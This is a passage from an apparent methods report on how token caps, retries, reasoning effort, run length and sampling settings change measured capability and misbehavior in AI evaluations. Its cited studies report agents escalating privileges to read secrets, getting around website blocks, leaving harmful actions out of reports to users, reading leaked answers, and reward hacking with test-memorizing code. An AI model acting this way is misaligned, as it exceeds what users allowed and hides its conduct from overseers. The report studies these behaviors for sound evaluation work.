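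A low token cap can hide a model's capabilities. In The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the agent has to work its way across several machines and take data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model AISI tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so testers using a 10-million-token cap would have concluded that none of them could do it.

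McFadyen and colleagues reduce this problem in The Last Ones by scoring the share of the 32 steps an agent completes, so the curve can rise long before any agent finishes the attack. Three of the five models were still making progress at the highest budgets. The curves for the other two had flattened, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps. When a curve is flat, a tester should therefore also report its height.

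Budgets also change estimates of how fast AI is improving. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, which AISI sets at 80%. For the strongest models, AISI's estimate on hacking tasks rises from about 2 hours at a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

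### Choosing the cap

The time a person needs for a task gives a first estimate of the tokens an agent needs. AISI compared the two on 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For each task, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever agent produced it. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, tasks that take an hour needed millions, and extrapolating to a week of work gives billions. Token use grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needed five to ten times as many tokens.

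Because these figures come from the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, a sensible cap is several times higher. AISI also warns that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. The estimate is most useful for spotting caps that are clearly too low, such as 1 million tokens for a task that takes an expert a full day.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already failed. In an invented example, ten runs capped at $2 each cost $20 and produce one success, or $20 per success. With a $6 cap, they cost $50 and produce five successes, or $10 per success. With a $20 cap, they cost $120 and produce six successes, or $20 per success again.

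AISI suggests using the lowest point of this curve to choose a budget. That works well for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can end a capability test too early. In the example, the lowest point is at $6, and a tester who stopped there would miss the sixth success. If no other run solved that task, the sixth success may be the most important result of the test.

Some testers cap dollars instead of tokens. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran agents under dollar caps on 39 hacking challenges and on 31 questions that ask an agent to investigate an attack from a company's security logs. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the hacking challenges at $0.80 per run and 86.4% at $2.10. On the investigation questions, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. A larger budget can therefore raise a model's score on one kind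 of task and barely change it on another, even in the same harness.

A dollar cap reflects what an attacker cares about, but the amount of work it allows varies widely between models. Under the same $2.10 cap, DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 145 tool calls per hacking run and GPT-5.5 made about 21. Prices also change, so a result at $2.10 per run becomes hard to interpret later unless the tester also logged the tokens.

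Refusals can also flatten a curve. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its hacking runs before making a tool call and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 and scored 9.4%. Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures but report them separately, and they caution that Fable's score of 0% doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. A larger budget would not have changed either result by much. A tester should check why the unsuccessful runs ended before reading a plateau as a limit of ability, since turn limits and timeouts can flatten a curve too.

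### Retries and who recognizes the right answer

Letting an agent answer more than once raised scores on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. The table gives the gain in points from the first answer to the best result at any number of answers, and how many answers it took to reach 90% of that gain.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Answers for 90% of the gain, without / with feedback |
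|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| Terminal-Bench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 3 / 3 |

Feedback clearly raised the final success rate only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro; the differences on the other three benchmarks could be due to chance. A few retries are enough on most benchmarks, but a tester who allowed only three answers on Humanity's Last Exam would miss part of the gain.

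How the runs ended helps explain the difference. McFadyen and colleagues found that, without feedback, at least 92% of runs on four of the benchmarks stopped because the agent kept giving the same answer, while 34% of runs on Terminal-Bench ran out of tokens. Raising the token cap could help the runs that ran out, but it would do little for an agent that keeps repeating its answer.

All of these gains depend on McFadyen and colleagues' scoring rule, which credits a run if any of its answers was right, even when the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. This rule assumes that someone can recognize the right answer. When they scored only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell the most on HealthBench, because models often found a good answer and then moved away from it. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models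 kept their right answers once they found them.

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds assumes that the attacker can tell which attempt worked. This is reasonable for someone breaking into a network, who can see whether the agent got in. But someone who asks for instructions in a field they don't understand may get one right answer among nine wrong ones and be unable to tell which it is. For tasks like this, testers should also report how often the final answer was right. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that another model could choose the right answer in many cases, so the final answer alone may understate what a careful attacker could get.

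Retries can also reward guessing. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because an agent that learns whether each answer is wrong can try every option. Each retry also gives an automated judge another chance to accept a wrong answer. The team checked its judge, GPT-4o-mini, against two stronger models and found that it had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 right ones, so its errors mostly lowered the scores.

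### One deep run against ten shallow ones

A tester with 10 million tokens for a task can use them in one run (serial compute) or in ten runs of 1 million tokens each (parallel compute). McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches at each benchmark's cap. In the parallel case, they counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it.

| Benchmark | One deep run | Ten shallow runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
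|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10M |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219K |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23K |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30M |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10M |

At the cap, ten shallow runs scored higher on all five benchmarks. They helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the model answers without tools. The other three give the agent a computer whose files and programs carry over from turn to turn. There the gain was 3 to 6 points and appeared only near the cap, because with smaller budgets each of the ten runs had too few tokens to get far enough into the task.

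The advantage of shallow runs also shrank with newer models. On FrontierMath, the three newest models (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten shallow runs than with one deep run. Attacking a network is more like the tasks that use a computer, because the agent has to keep track of what it has already found. A tester with limited money should therefore make runs deeper before adding more of them.

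Real attackers don't face exactly this choice, because a group with money can pay for ten deep runs. The later section on best-of-n covers how success grows with the number of separate runs.

### Reasoning effort

McFadyen and colleagues ran the main experiment only at high effort, with xhigh for the Claude models, high for the GPT models and a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per response. Measuring the effect of effort requires running the experiment at several effort settings, so their curves don't show it.

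Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on four benchmarks at different effort levels. For five of these models, the table shows the share of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks solved at each level. Dashes mark levels that the study didn't run.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 49% | 53% | 63% | 71% | – |
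| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 76% | 76% | 85% | 82% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 57% | 64% | 71% | 75% | – |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | – | 78% | – | 81% | – | 73% |
| Inkling (open weights) | 43% | 32% | 29% | 36% | – | 37% |

More effort usually helped, and it helped GPT-5.6 Luna a great deal. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did best one step below the highest level tested, and Inkling did best with reasoning switched off. Each figure comes from one run per task and has a margin of error of roughly ±10 points, so small differences between neighboring levels mean little. Sun and colleagues didn't test the GPT-5.6 and Claude models at max effort because of its price, so their results don't show how those models perform at the highest setting an attacker can buy.

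McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that longer runs can lower performance. Sun and colleagues report that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents. A tester therefore can't assume that the highest effort level gives the best score.

#### Solved sets that are not nested

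Sun and colleagues found that agents often lacked "nesting", meaning that an agent at higher effort solves everything it solved at lower effort, plus some harder tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models lost at least one task between their lowest and highest effort levels.

Much of this may be chance. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each of the 89 tasks, whatever the effort level. With one run per task at each level, it would lose about 14 tasks and gain about 14 others (89 × 0.8 × 0.2) by chance alone. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance. They also examined published results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs at each level, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at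 the higher level failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between high and xhigh effort.

One genuine success is enough to show a capability, so a tester with results at several reasoning effort levels should count every task solved at any level, whether the failures at other levels came from chance or from the effort setting.

A tester doesn't necessarily need to spread runs evenly over the effort levels. On DeepSWE, Sun and colleagues compared three ways of using a second attempt after a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.6% of tasks with two tries at low effort, 76.8% with a try at low and then one at xhigh, and 79.9% with two tries at xhigh. The order was the same for all five models compared, so adding a second xhigh run solved more tasks than adding a low-effort run before the xhigh one. Trying low and then xhigh was cheaper, at $3.80 per task against $6.04 for two tries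 at xhigh, but that saving matters much less to a tester measuring the limit of an agent's ability than to a customer.

#### Effort uses up the budget

On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average run grew from 14.7 responses at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh and cost about 4.5 times as much. A token cap that leaves plenty of room at low effort may therefore cut off many runs at xhigh, and the tester could wrongly conclude that extra reasoning made the model perform worse. SWE-Bench Pro's scoring rules make this mistake easy, because they count a correct repair as a failure if the run costs more than $5.

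Switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save tokens. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 responses with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. A tester should plot success against tokens and check the slope at each effort level, starting with the highest, where runs are most likely to hit the cap.

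#### Gains that come from finding the answer

Some of the gain from higher effort came from a flaw in the test. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks include the software's version history, which sometimes contains the correct repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read the repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. Sun and colleagues then removed the history, restricted network access and ran the same 44 tasks again. Sol's score had risen from 61% at low effort to 77% at xhigh on the original tasks, but it was 59% at both settings on the corrected ones.

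Kimi K3 and DeepSeek v4 Flash still improved with effort in the corrected version, by 16 and 18 points between their lowest reasoning level and max, so the flaw doesn't explain all of the improvement. But a high-effort agent searches more widely and may find a leaked answer that a low-effort agent would miss. A tester who sees a jump at high effort should read some of the successful runs before reporting a dangerous capability.

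#### Effort changes what the agent tries

An agent can work differently at different reasoning effort levels in ways its score doesn't show. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten research projects, each with code that trains or modifies an AI model, and asked them to improve the method. An agent had four hours on one graphics processor. The team then reran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model. A score of 0.1 matches the original method, and 1.0 is the best possible result. The test matters for safety because an AI that can improve AI training could speed up the development of more capable systems.

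The share of submissions that changed how the model learns, for example by changing its training objective, rose from 8% at the lowest effort level to 64% at the highest. The rest changed only settings such as how long training ran or how often it saved its progress. The average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that more effort helps mainly by getting agents to attempt the kinds of changes that raise scores, rather than by improving each attempt. A low-effort test would have shown agents that mostly adjust settings, which might reassure a reader that their research ability is limited.

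The 8% and 64% come from different sets of models. Only the three GPT-5.6 models, run in OpenAI's Codex software, had the lowest level, while the highest level also included two Claude models. The evidence for the rise in score is stronger, since the score rose at every step within the GPT-5.6 models alone, from 0.094 to 0.204.

Claude Opus 5 didn't follow the pattern. It scored 0.288 at medium effort, the best result in the study, and 0.225 at max. Its largest drop, from 0.278 at high to 0.190 at xhigh, came almost entirely from one of the ten projects, where its score fell from 1.000 to 0.144. Each configuration attempted each project only once, so the extra thinking may have caused that fall, or it may have been a single unlucky run.

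## Measuring misbehavior across reasoning effort and run length

A capability tester can count a task as solved if the agent solved it at any effort level, but misbehavior rates at different levels don't combine that way. Testers also have no reliable way to predict the level at which an agent will behave worst, so they can't save money by measuring only that level. Agents behaved worse at higher effort in some studies and better in others, and in one study the setting made almost no difference.

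The researchers also offer different explanations, which give a tester some idea of whether more reasoning effort might increase or reduce misbehavior in a new test.

### When the agent has to notice harm

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help with a harmful goal that they can infer only by combining information from across a long text. The team ran GPT-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, at three levels of reasoning effort. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning it fulfilled the harmful goal.

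The table shows the share of answers that did not fulfill it.

| Length of surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

The model fulfilled the harmful goal less often with more effort, particularly in long texts, but it still did so in 37% of the long cases at high effort. One of the low-effort figures seems to be wrong. Fu and colleagues give a low-effort average of 27.0% over three text lengths, but with two of the figures at 72% and 12%, the average would be at least 28% even if the third were zero. The improvement from medium to high effort doesn't depend on those numbers.

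This measure counts muddled or incomplete answers as safe, as well as refusals. That probably doesn't explain the improvement, because a model that thinks longer should give fewer muddled answers.

To find out why effort helped, the team examined the reasoning of a smaller model, GPT-oss-20b, on texts of 16,000 tokens. At low effort, its reasoning averaged 311 characters, and in 72.7% of cases it combined the passages without recognizing that the result was harmful. At high effort, the reasoning was about twelve times as long, and that share fell to 13.0%. The share of cases in which the model warned about the harm but helped anyway fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%. Extra reasoning therefore did more to help the model notice the harm than to make it act on it. Fu and colleagues caution that they only observed these patterns, so better recognition may not be the whole reason for the improvement.

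OpenAI researchers had already argued in January 2025 that longer thinking makes a model harder to attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues gave o1-preview and o1-mini, the company's first reasoning models, more time to think while attackers tried to elicit wrong or forbidden answers. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell toward zero as thinking time grew, even though the models had not been trained against those attacks. The exceptions included requests where it was debatable whether the model should answer at all.

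*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, a reply by Wu, Xiang and colleagues later that year, found a similar benefit in open-weight models but argued that it depends on the attacker being unable to read the reasoning. If the attacker can read it, longer reasoning gives forbidden material more places to appear, and robustness fell as the reasoning grew. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can read its reasoning. A tester who scores only the final answers could therefore report that more effort makes the model safer when, for some attackers, it makes the model less safe.

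### When the agent meets an obstacle

The tests above used harmful requests. An agent can also cause harm while doing a harmless task if something goes wrong and it looks for a way around the problem.

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, simulated seven ordinary faults, such as a missing file, a denied permission and a website that temporarily refuses further requests. They then gave agents simple tasks, such as summarizing a file. Nobody tried to attack or mislead the agents. The researchers use "meltdown" for unsafe or harmful behavior in response to such a fault. In one run, GPT-5.4 was denied access to a protected file. It searched the computer's logs, found that it had administrator rights, and used them to print the system's stored settings, including the protected value and an unrelated secret key.

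In the main experiment, 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a fault (65%) contained at least one meltdown behavior of medium or high severity. The agents left about half of these behaviors out of their final reports to the user.

The team then varied effort for GPT-5, using minimal, low, medium and high. They used two harnesses, with 84 runs per level in each. Three of the 13 types of meltdown behavior generally became more common as effort rose:

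- getting around a website's access limits;
- using higher privileges on the computer than the task called for;
- weakening the security of a network connection.

Jha and colleagues link this rise to creative thinking, since an agent has to think of such workarounds before using them. Meltdowns occurred at every effort level, and more thinking did not make them less frequent overall.

The evidence that more reasoning effort didn't reduce misbehavior is stronger than the evidence that it increased it. The paper shows the counts by effort level only in charts and describes the rise as a general tendency. Misbehavior rose in three of the 13 types, and one or two of those increases could be due to chance.

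Still, the explanation is consistent with the results in the previous section, where GPT-5.6 Sol found leaked repairs far more often at xhigh effort than at low. A wider search can also find ways to finish a task that the user or tester would forbid.

The result depended on the faults. When the agents did the same tasks without a fault, 406 successful runs contained one behavior of medium severity and none of high severity. A tester who compared effort levels only on tasks without faults would have found a rate near zero at every level and might have concluded that effort doesn't matter.

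Together, the two studies suggest that more thinking may help when the agent has to recognize that a request is harmful, and may hurt when the request is harmless but the agent is blocked. However, the studies used different models, and only Jha and colleagues gave them tools, so something other than the type of request might explain the contrast.

### When the problem is a habit

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leave code alone when it has already been fixed. The researchers took 200 real bug reports and gave agents the software with the repair already in place. The right response, which they call abstention, was to leave the program's code unchanged, though agents could edit comments, documentation and tests without penalty. The five models made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

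The team ran GPT-5.4 mini at four effort levels. The rate of correct abstention was 61.5% at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. Each figure has a margin of about 7 points either way, so the 4.3-point gain could easily be chance. The study's main experiment also ran the model at extra high effort, with what appears to be the same prompt, and the rate there was 60.5%. Repeating the test seems to have changed the result by 5.3 points, more than raising effort from low to extra high did.

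Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. In the main experiment, telling the agent to edit the code lowered correct abstention from 60.5% to 36.5%. Telling it to reproduce the bug first, and to make no change if the bug was already gone, raised the rate to 88.5%. Telling it to reproduce the bug, but not that it could then stop, lowered the rate to 47.5%.

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agents don't fail because they reason too little. They suggest that training rewards models for producing repairs, so an agent tends to make one unless told that leaving the code alone is a good outcome. The transcripts support this, because agents often edited the code even after finding that the bug was gone. More reasoning is unlikely to help in those cases.

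The result shows that prompt wording can matter more than the effort setting. But it comes from one small model and one kind of mistake, so effort may still affect needless edits in other cases. A tester who compares effort levels should therefore keep the prompt identical and, if money allows, repeat the comparison with a second prompt.

### When the world moves while the agent thinks

In most tests, nothing changes until the agent acts, however long it thinks. For *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a simulated city in which pedestrians and vehicles keep moving while an agent decides where to go next. The agent controls a delivery robot that has to reach a destination without colliding with anything, touching hazards such as oil, or breaking traffic rules.

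The team first compared this city with a version that paused while the agent was thinking. Eight models, at their default effort levels, drove the same 36 routes in the most crowded setting of each version. They reached the destination in 91.3% of paused runs and 94.1% of real-time runs, so the agents seemed equally competent in both. But they averaged 3.3 collisions per paused run and 40.7 per real-time run. About 84% of the real-time collisions happened while the agent was deciding what to do.

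Xu and colleagues then ran each model at three effort levels in the moving city. The table gives average collisions per run and average response time.

| Model | Collisions, lower effort | Collisions, middle effort | Collisions, higher effort | Seconds per decision, lower / higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.0 | 29.8 | 51.8 | 6.4 / 14.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 10.2 / 13.0 |
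| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.3 | 18.9 | 64.9 | 2.8 / 51.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.2 | 20.9 | 46.6 | 3.5 / 24.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.6 | 33.0 | 81.2 | 5.4 / 36.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (vision version) | 55.2 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 33.8 / 66.4 |
| Inkling | 29.8 | 36.6 | 49.4 | 7.9 / 49.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 37.8 | 78.4 | 90.1 | 10.4 / 53.1 |

The lower level is "low" for every model. The middle level is "medium" for Astra, Sol and Gemini and "high" for the others. The higher level is the top of each model's range, which is "high" for Gemini, "xhigh" for Grok and "max" for the rest.

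From the middle to the higher level, every model responded more slowly and had a worse safety score, which combines collisions, hazards and traffic violations. From the lower to the middle level, collisions rose for five models and fell for Sol, Fable and Sonnet. The middle level was the safest for those three, which a tester who ran only the lowest and highest levels would have missed.

Higher reasoning effort had two opposing effects on Sonnet. As effort rose, its collisions while moving fell from 24.3 to 8.9 and then to 1.8 per run, so it seems to have chosen better moves. Its collisions while thinking went from 13.9 to 12.0 and then to 44.7. At the highest level, the agent stood in the street for 24 seconds before each move, and the added collisions while thinking outnumbered those it avoided while moving. Higher effort didn't always lead to better moves, as Astra's collisions while moving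 rose from 3.3 to 17.0.

The collision counts somewhat exaggerate the danger. The simulator can count one long contact several times, so a pedestrian who keeps touching a stationary robot may add many collisions. The most serious accidents, where a vehicle hit the robot and ended the run, fell slightly from the default effort level to the highest, from 17 to 14 in 288 runs. Unlike these agents, a real delivery robot would probably have a fast, simple controller to move it out of the way while the model is reasoning.

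The lesson is narrower for an agent that works on a computer, because many of its tasks do wait while it thinks. But prices change, colleagues edit the same files, and someone may withdraw a permission, so an agent that checks the state of a system, thinks for a minute and then acts may be acting on old information. If customers will use the agent in such conditions, a test that pauses the environment while the agent thinks could show a benefit from higher effort that customers wouldn't get.

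### Longer runs leave more room for misbehavior

Higher effort often makes runs longer, so a comparison of effort levels can turn into a comparison of run lengths. On software tasks in the previous section, GPT-5.6 Sol needed an average of 14.7 responses at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. Suppose it had a 1% chance of misbehaving in each response, whatever the effort level. The chance of at least one incident in a run of $n$ responses would be

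$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

which is about 14% for 14.7 responses and 25% for 28.4. The misbehavior rate per run would nearly double although the agent was no more inclined to misbehave at any given moment.

Customers need the rate per run to know how likely a run is to go wrong, while researchers also need the rate per step to know whether thinking changes the agent's choices. Jha and colleagues report 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 in runs with a fault, compared with 0.41 per 1,000 in successful runs without one, so the faults did more than make the runs longer.

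Their runs with a meltdown were also longer than those without one. Part of this difference follows by definition, because searching a stranger's website for a missing file, for instance, adds steps to the run. Longer runs may cause meltdowns, meltdowns may lengthen runs, or both.

#### What a step limit hides

To assess stopping runs early as a safeguard, Jha and colleagues calculated how many meltdowns different step limits would have prevented and how many successful runs without a fault they would have cut off. Their counts also show what a tester would have measured under each limit. The counts cover 1,920 runs, of which 1,244 had a meltdown, and exclude a small pilot study with Claude Code.

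| Step limit | Meltdowns prevented | Meltdown rate a tester would see | Successful fault-free runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.8% | 20% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 32% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 52% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 61% | 4.4% |
| None | 0% | 65% | 0% |

The third column is calculated from the counts. With a limit of 5 steps, for example, 621 of the 1,244 meltdowns would still have happened, and 621 out of 1,920 is 32%. As with token budgets, this assumes the agents didn't know about the limit.

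A step limit that prevents half of the meltdowns also ends more than a third of the good runs. The true share is probably higher, because the good runs in the table had no fault to deal with, and faults made runs two to three times as long on average. An agent that was handling a fault properly would therefore be more likely to hit the limit.

A low step limit understates the meltdown rate. The same agents on the same tasks would show a rate of 20% or 65%, depending only on when the tester stopped them. Testers often set low limits to save money, and a reader who sees a rate of 20% has no reason to suspect the limit unless the report states it. Harnesses also count steps differently, so a limit of 10 steps in one may allow more work than the same limit in another.

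By contrast, Claude Code's /goal mode keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal the user has set. In the pilot study, Claude Opus 4.8 did 40 runs in normal mode and 40 in /goal mode. Meltdown behaviors rose from 39 to 52, and the number the agent carried out successfully rose from 26 to 35. In one /goal run, the agent found that something was blocking its access to a website, reported this and stopped. The mode then prompted it to continue, and it got around the block. A test in normal mode would have recorded the agent stopping but not the workaround.

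#### More steps toward a visible score

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked at longer programming runs. It asked agents to build 30 pieces of software from written specifications, from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as specified. The researchers subtracted the hidden pass rate from the visible one, so an agent that passed 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones would have a gap of 35 points.

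An outer program repeatedly sent the agent back to its code to raise the visible score. The researchers tried three such programs. The first had the agent improve a single version of the code step by step. The second did the same but kept the version with the best visible score. The third explored several branches and built on the most promising one.

The gap did not close with more steps under any of the programs. It widened in the later steps under the first and third programs, and stayed flatter when the program kept the best-scoring version. The 90th-percentile gap often grew as the run went on.

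Zhao and colleagues explain that every further step gives an agent another chance to improve the software or to find a shortcut. An agent can add a fix for one visible test without improving the design that the hidden tests depend on. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs.

The researchers count the whole gap as reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. This is too broad because an honest but weak agent may build features that pass one at a time and fail together, which would produce the same gap as cheating. Weaker models did have larger gaps, although nearly all models did equally well on the visible tests. The gap is a good measure of how far to trust the visible score, but a tester would have to read the code to find out how often agents cheated.

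### Agents too weak to misbehave

The opposite mistake is to read a low misbehavior rate as a sign of safety when the agent was unable to do much. To measure deception, *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents play a version of Among Us, in which two impostors secretly kill the other six players and lie about it in meetings. In most matches, the agents had a map that tracked where the other players were.

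When the researchers gave the impostors only their own first-person view, the impostors made no kills in ten games, five with each of two models. GPT-4.1-mini's win rate fell from 40% to 0%, and Qwen3.6-27B's fell from 40% to 20%. Qwen3.6-27B's single win came only because the impostors win when time runs out. Judged by kills alone, both agents would look harmless, but they had just lost track of the other players. Ahn and colleagues warn that some of the behavior they count as deception may be ordinary skill at the game.

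Low effort can weaken an agent in the same way. The agent may give up or run out of ideas before it reaches the point where it could do harm. If so, its misbehavior rate rises with effort because it gets further. Customers who run the agent at higher effort still face more misbehavior, but the tester should attribute the rise to greater capability and not suggest that more thinking worsened the agent's intentions.

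An agent can also look safe because it is too passive. In the study of needless edits, an agent that never changed anything would have scored 100%. Gloaguen and colleagues checked for this with 150 cases where an earlier repair was wrong or incomplete. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 77.3% of these cases with the plain prompt, and in 93.6% with the prompt that had done best on the finished repairs.

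For these reasons, a tester should report task completion beside misbehavior at every effort level. The table shows invented results for one agent.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that completed the task | 30 | 80 |
| Runs with misbehavior | 4 | 8 |
| Incidents per 100 completed tasks | 13 | 10 |

Low effort produces about half as many incidents per run, but high effort would be slightly safer per completed task if customers start a new run whenever one fails. Completing 100 tasks would then take about 333 runs at low effort, with about 13 incidents, and 125 runs at high effort, with 10. If customers instead give up after one failure, the rate per run is the right one to use.

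Completion rate can't substitute for a measure of safety. In the simulated city, the agents reached their destinations in about 94% of runs at the default level and about 95% at the highest, while average collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0.

### Testing every level that a user can select

These results support a fairly simple procedure for a misbehavior test.

1. List every effort level and extra-thinking mode that a user can select, and mark the default. Run the same tasks at all of them, with the same prompt, tools and harness. If that costs too much, run the lowest level, the default, the highest, and one in between where the default is at either end. Don't estimate the missing levels by drawing a line between the others, because the safest level may be in the middle.
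2. Include tasks where misbehavior is possible. Some should contain an obstacle, such as a missing file or a denied permission, and each of these needs a matching version without the obstacle. Some should also call for no action, so that the test can catch an agent that always acts.
3. Let runs go on as long as they would for a customer. Log the step at which each incident happens, so that the rate under any shorter limit can be worked out afterwards from the same runs.
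4. Record how each run ended. If a run hit a token limit or stopped because of a software error, list it separately and don't count it as good behavior.
5. For each level, report the share of runs that completed the task, the share with misbehavior, and the share with both. Add the number of incidents per 1,000 steps and the average run length, so that a reader can see whether a higher rate came only from longer runs.
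6. Read some of the clean runs at each level and check whether the agent reached a point where it could have misbehaved. Where the reasoning is visible, also count how often the agent mentions that it may be in a test. If such mentions become more common at higher effort, a lower misbehavior rate there may not carry over to customers.
7. Where time matters in real use, run the test in an environment that keeps changing while the agent thinks, and report the average response time at each level.

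A reader can use the same list to judge a system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a new model. Suppose a card gives a single misbehavior rate, measured at high effort, for a model whose default is medium. Most customers may never use high effort, and the studies above give no general rule for estimating the rate at the level they do use. Reporting rates with thinking on and off is better, but the rate can be higher at a level in between. If the card leaves out task completion, the reader can't tell whether a low rate came from good behavior or from an agent that got little done.

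## Choosing temperature and other sampling controls

Temperature, top-p and top-k can change both what an agent manages to do and how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. Some providers fix these settings. Where users can set them, most of the evidence on which values to choose comes from tests of open-weight models.

### The joint test by national institutes

In January 2026, a network of government AI institutes published the results of a joint test of agents, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another covered hacking. UK AISI led the hacking part, in which testers changed one setting at a time.

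Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia tested agents built on two openly released models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on 40 hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 much easier ones from Intercode. The baseline was a temperature of 0.7, a budget of 2.5 million tokens, ten runs per task, and access to a command line and Python. The teams then tried temperatures of 0.55, 0.85, 1.0 and 1.15, a budget of 5 million tokens, two other prompts, and runs without one of the two tools.

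Ten runs of a task produce a count, such as six successes out of ten. To estimate how each setting shifted these counts, the teams compared several statistical models and kept the one that fitted best, a hierarchical Beta-Binomial model. Its standard form is

$$y_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, p_i), \qquad p_i \sim \text{Beta}(\mu_i\phi,\ (1-\mu_i)\phi)$$

Here $y_i$ is the number of successes in $n_i$ runs, and $p_i$ is the agent's real chance of success. The statistical model predicts an average chance $\mu_i$ from the task, the agent and the settings, and $\phi$ measures how closely the real chances cluster around that prediction. The model is hierarchical because it groups tasks by benchmark, and it also shares information between the two agents. One term lets temperature affect Model E and Model F differently. The teams gave that term a stronger starting assumption of no effect than the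 others, so it took clearer evidence to show a difference.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. Neither the prompts nor the loss of one tool had a significant effect. Higher temperature significantly lowered Model E's success rate and had no clear effect on Model F's.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 1 (no cutoff) | 0.95 |
| Top-k | None | 64 |
| Effect of higher temperature | Significant decline | No clear effect |
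| Failed Cybench runs that hit the token limit | 81% | 19% |
| Intercode runs that hit the token limit | 22% | 4% |
| Intercode tasks solved in some runs but not others | 39 of 79 | 45 of 79 |

#### Where Model E did best

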